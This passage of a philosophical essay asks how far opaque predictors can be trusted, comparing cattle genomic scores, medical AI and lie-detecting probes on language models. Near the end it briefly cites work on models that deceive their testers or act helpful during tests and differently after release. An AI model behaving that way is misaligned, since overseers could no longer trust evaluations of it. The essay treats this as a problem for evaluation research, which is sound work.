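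Durán agrees that accuracy isn't enough. He discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to identify criminals from more than 1,850 ID photos. It had an AUROC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not just memorized the faces. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. He therefore wants evidence of technical performance, a sound connection with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people. Even with all this evidence, a predictor may be reliable only in some places. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often failed to match those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

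### The link between model and world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, puts the connection with scientific knowledge at the center. She argues that what limits our understanding of a phenomenon is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to it, and not the model's opacity. She compares three networks that are equally opaque:

- One recognizes melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is evidence of cancer, so the link is strong.
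- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for it routinely. This suggests that the network partly relied on doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
- A third guesses sexual orientation from photos on dating sites. Given five photos of each man, it could pick out the gay man from a pair 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose. Sullivan finds almost no link to the causes of orientation.

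By her standard, breeders understand more about GEBVs than you would guess from the list of marker effects. They don't know what most markers do, but they know how animals inherit DNA, which explains why the predictions work and why they often fail in later generations or other breeds. Probe researchers have no comparable theory to explain why a direction found in staged lies should also appear in other lies.

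Sullivan writes about understanding, so applying her argument to trust is a further step. Some philosophers also reject her conclusion, replying that an opaque model can't give us explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something happens. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) compares machine learning models with phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without deriving it from underlying causes. GBLUP fits that description fairly well. A breeder can rank bulls without settling this dispute, because she needs the pattern to continue but doesn't need the score to explain milk yield.

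Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that the harm an error could do raises the standard both for testing a model against the world and for transparency about how it works. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty to follow them. But they worry that doctors can't properly discuss a recommendation with a patient if nobody can explain how the system produced it. Patients are owed that explanation, and greater accuracy would not replace it. A bull's owner might also like an explanation, but cattle breeding doesn't require informed consent from the animals.

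In AI safety, people demand explanations for a different reason. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral tests aren't robust against a model that deceives its testers, so researchers also need to study what happens inside the model. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms where reliable outcome data are missing, but it doesn't show that a partial explanation would be better than a tested predictor. The surgeons who removed too much tissue had an explanation, and Barez and colleagues themselves list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

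### Five uses for a score

People disagree less once they say what they want to use the predictor for. Ranking cases of a familiar kind requires the least evidence, because good results on new cases of that kind are enough. A breeder choosing among this year's Holstein calves needs only this, as does a company that can read only 1% of its conversations and wants to choose them better than at random. Neither needs to know the mechanism, and an error in the scale of the scores does no harm if it affects all the candidates alike.

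Predicted probabilities need to have the right values as well as rank cases in the right order. Logistic regression produces numbers that look like probabilities, but they depend on how common positive cases were in training. Suppose half the training texts were harmful and the probe gives a new request a 95% probability of being harmful (odds of 19 to 1). If only one request in 10,000 is really harmful, the odds become 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests otherwise resemble those in the training set. Bias and slope statistics can reveal when scores are miscalibrated, and *Semi-parametric validation of genomic predictions and polygenic risk scores* applies them to predictions of human disease risk. Gianola notes that breeders can calibrate predictions this way but can't calibrate inferences about genes, because nobody observes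 a marker's true effect.

Past accuracy is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. Gianola quotes the statisticians George Box and Norman Draper: "Never extrapolate beyond the experimental region". Breeders extrapolate a little in every generation and find out a few years later whether their predictions held. To trust a predictor on a new breed or a new kind of lie, the user needs either labelled cases from the new setting or a causal reason to expect the old pattern to continue.

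Using a predictor to guide an intervention requires causal knowledge, though not always knowledge of each individual cause. In a well-known medical example, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent them home because of their low predicted risk could have killed them. More data of the same kind would have made the prediction more accurate but no safer to act on. GEBVs can guide the choice of parents without identifying any causal variant, but they can't guide gene editing, which requires knowing which variants are causal.

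Certifying that something is absent is the hardest use for a probe. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its model lies in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. With a perfect detector, the company would need about 30,000 independent conversations without a lie. If the detector caught only half of all lies, the company would need about 60,000 conversations without an alarm. If the detector never caught some kind of lie, no number of conversations without an alarm would rule that kind out. The conversations would also have to resemble those in real use, and Smith and colleagues point out that a scheming model could be helpful during tests and behave differently after release.
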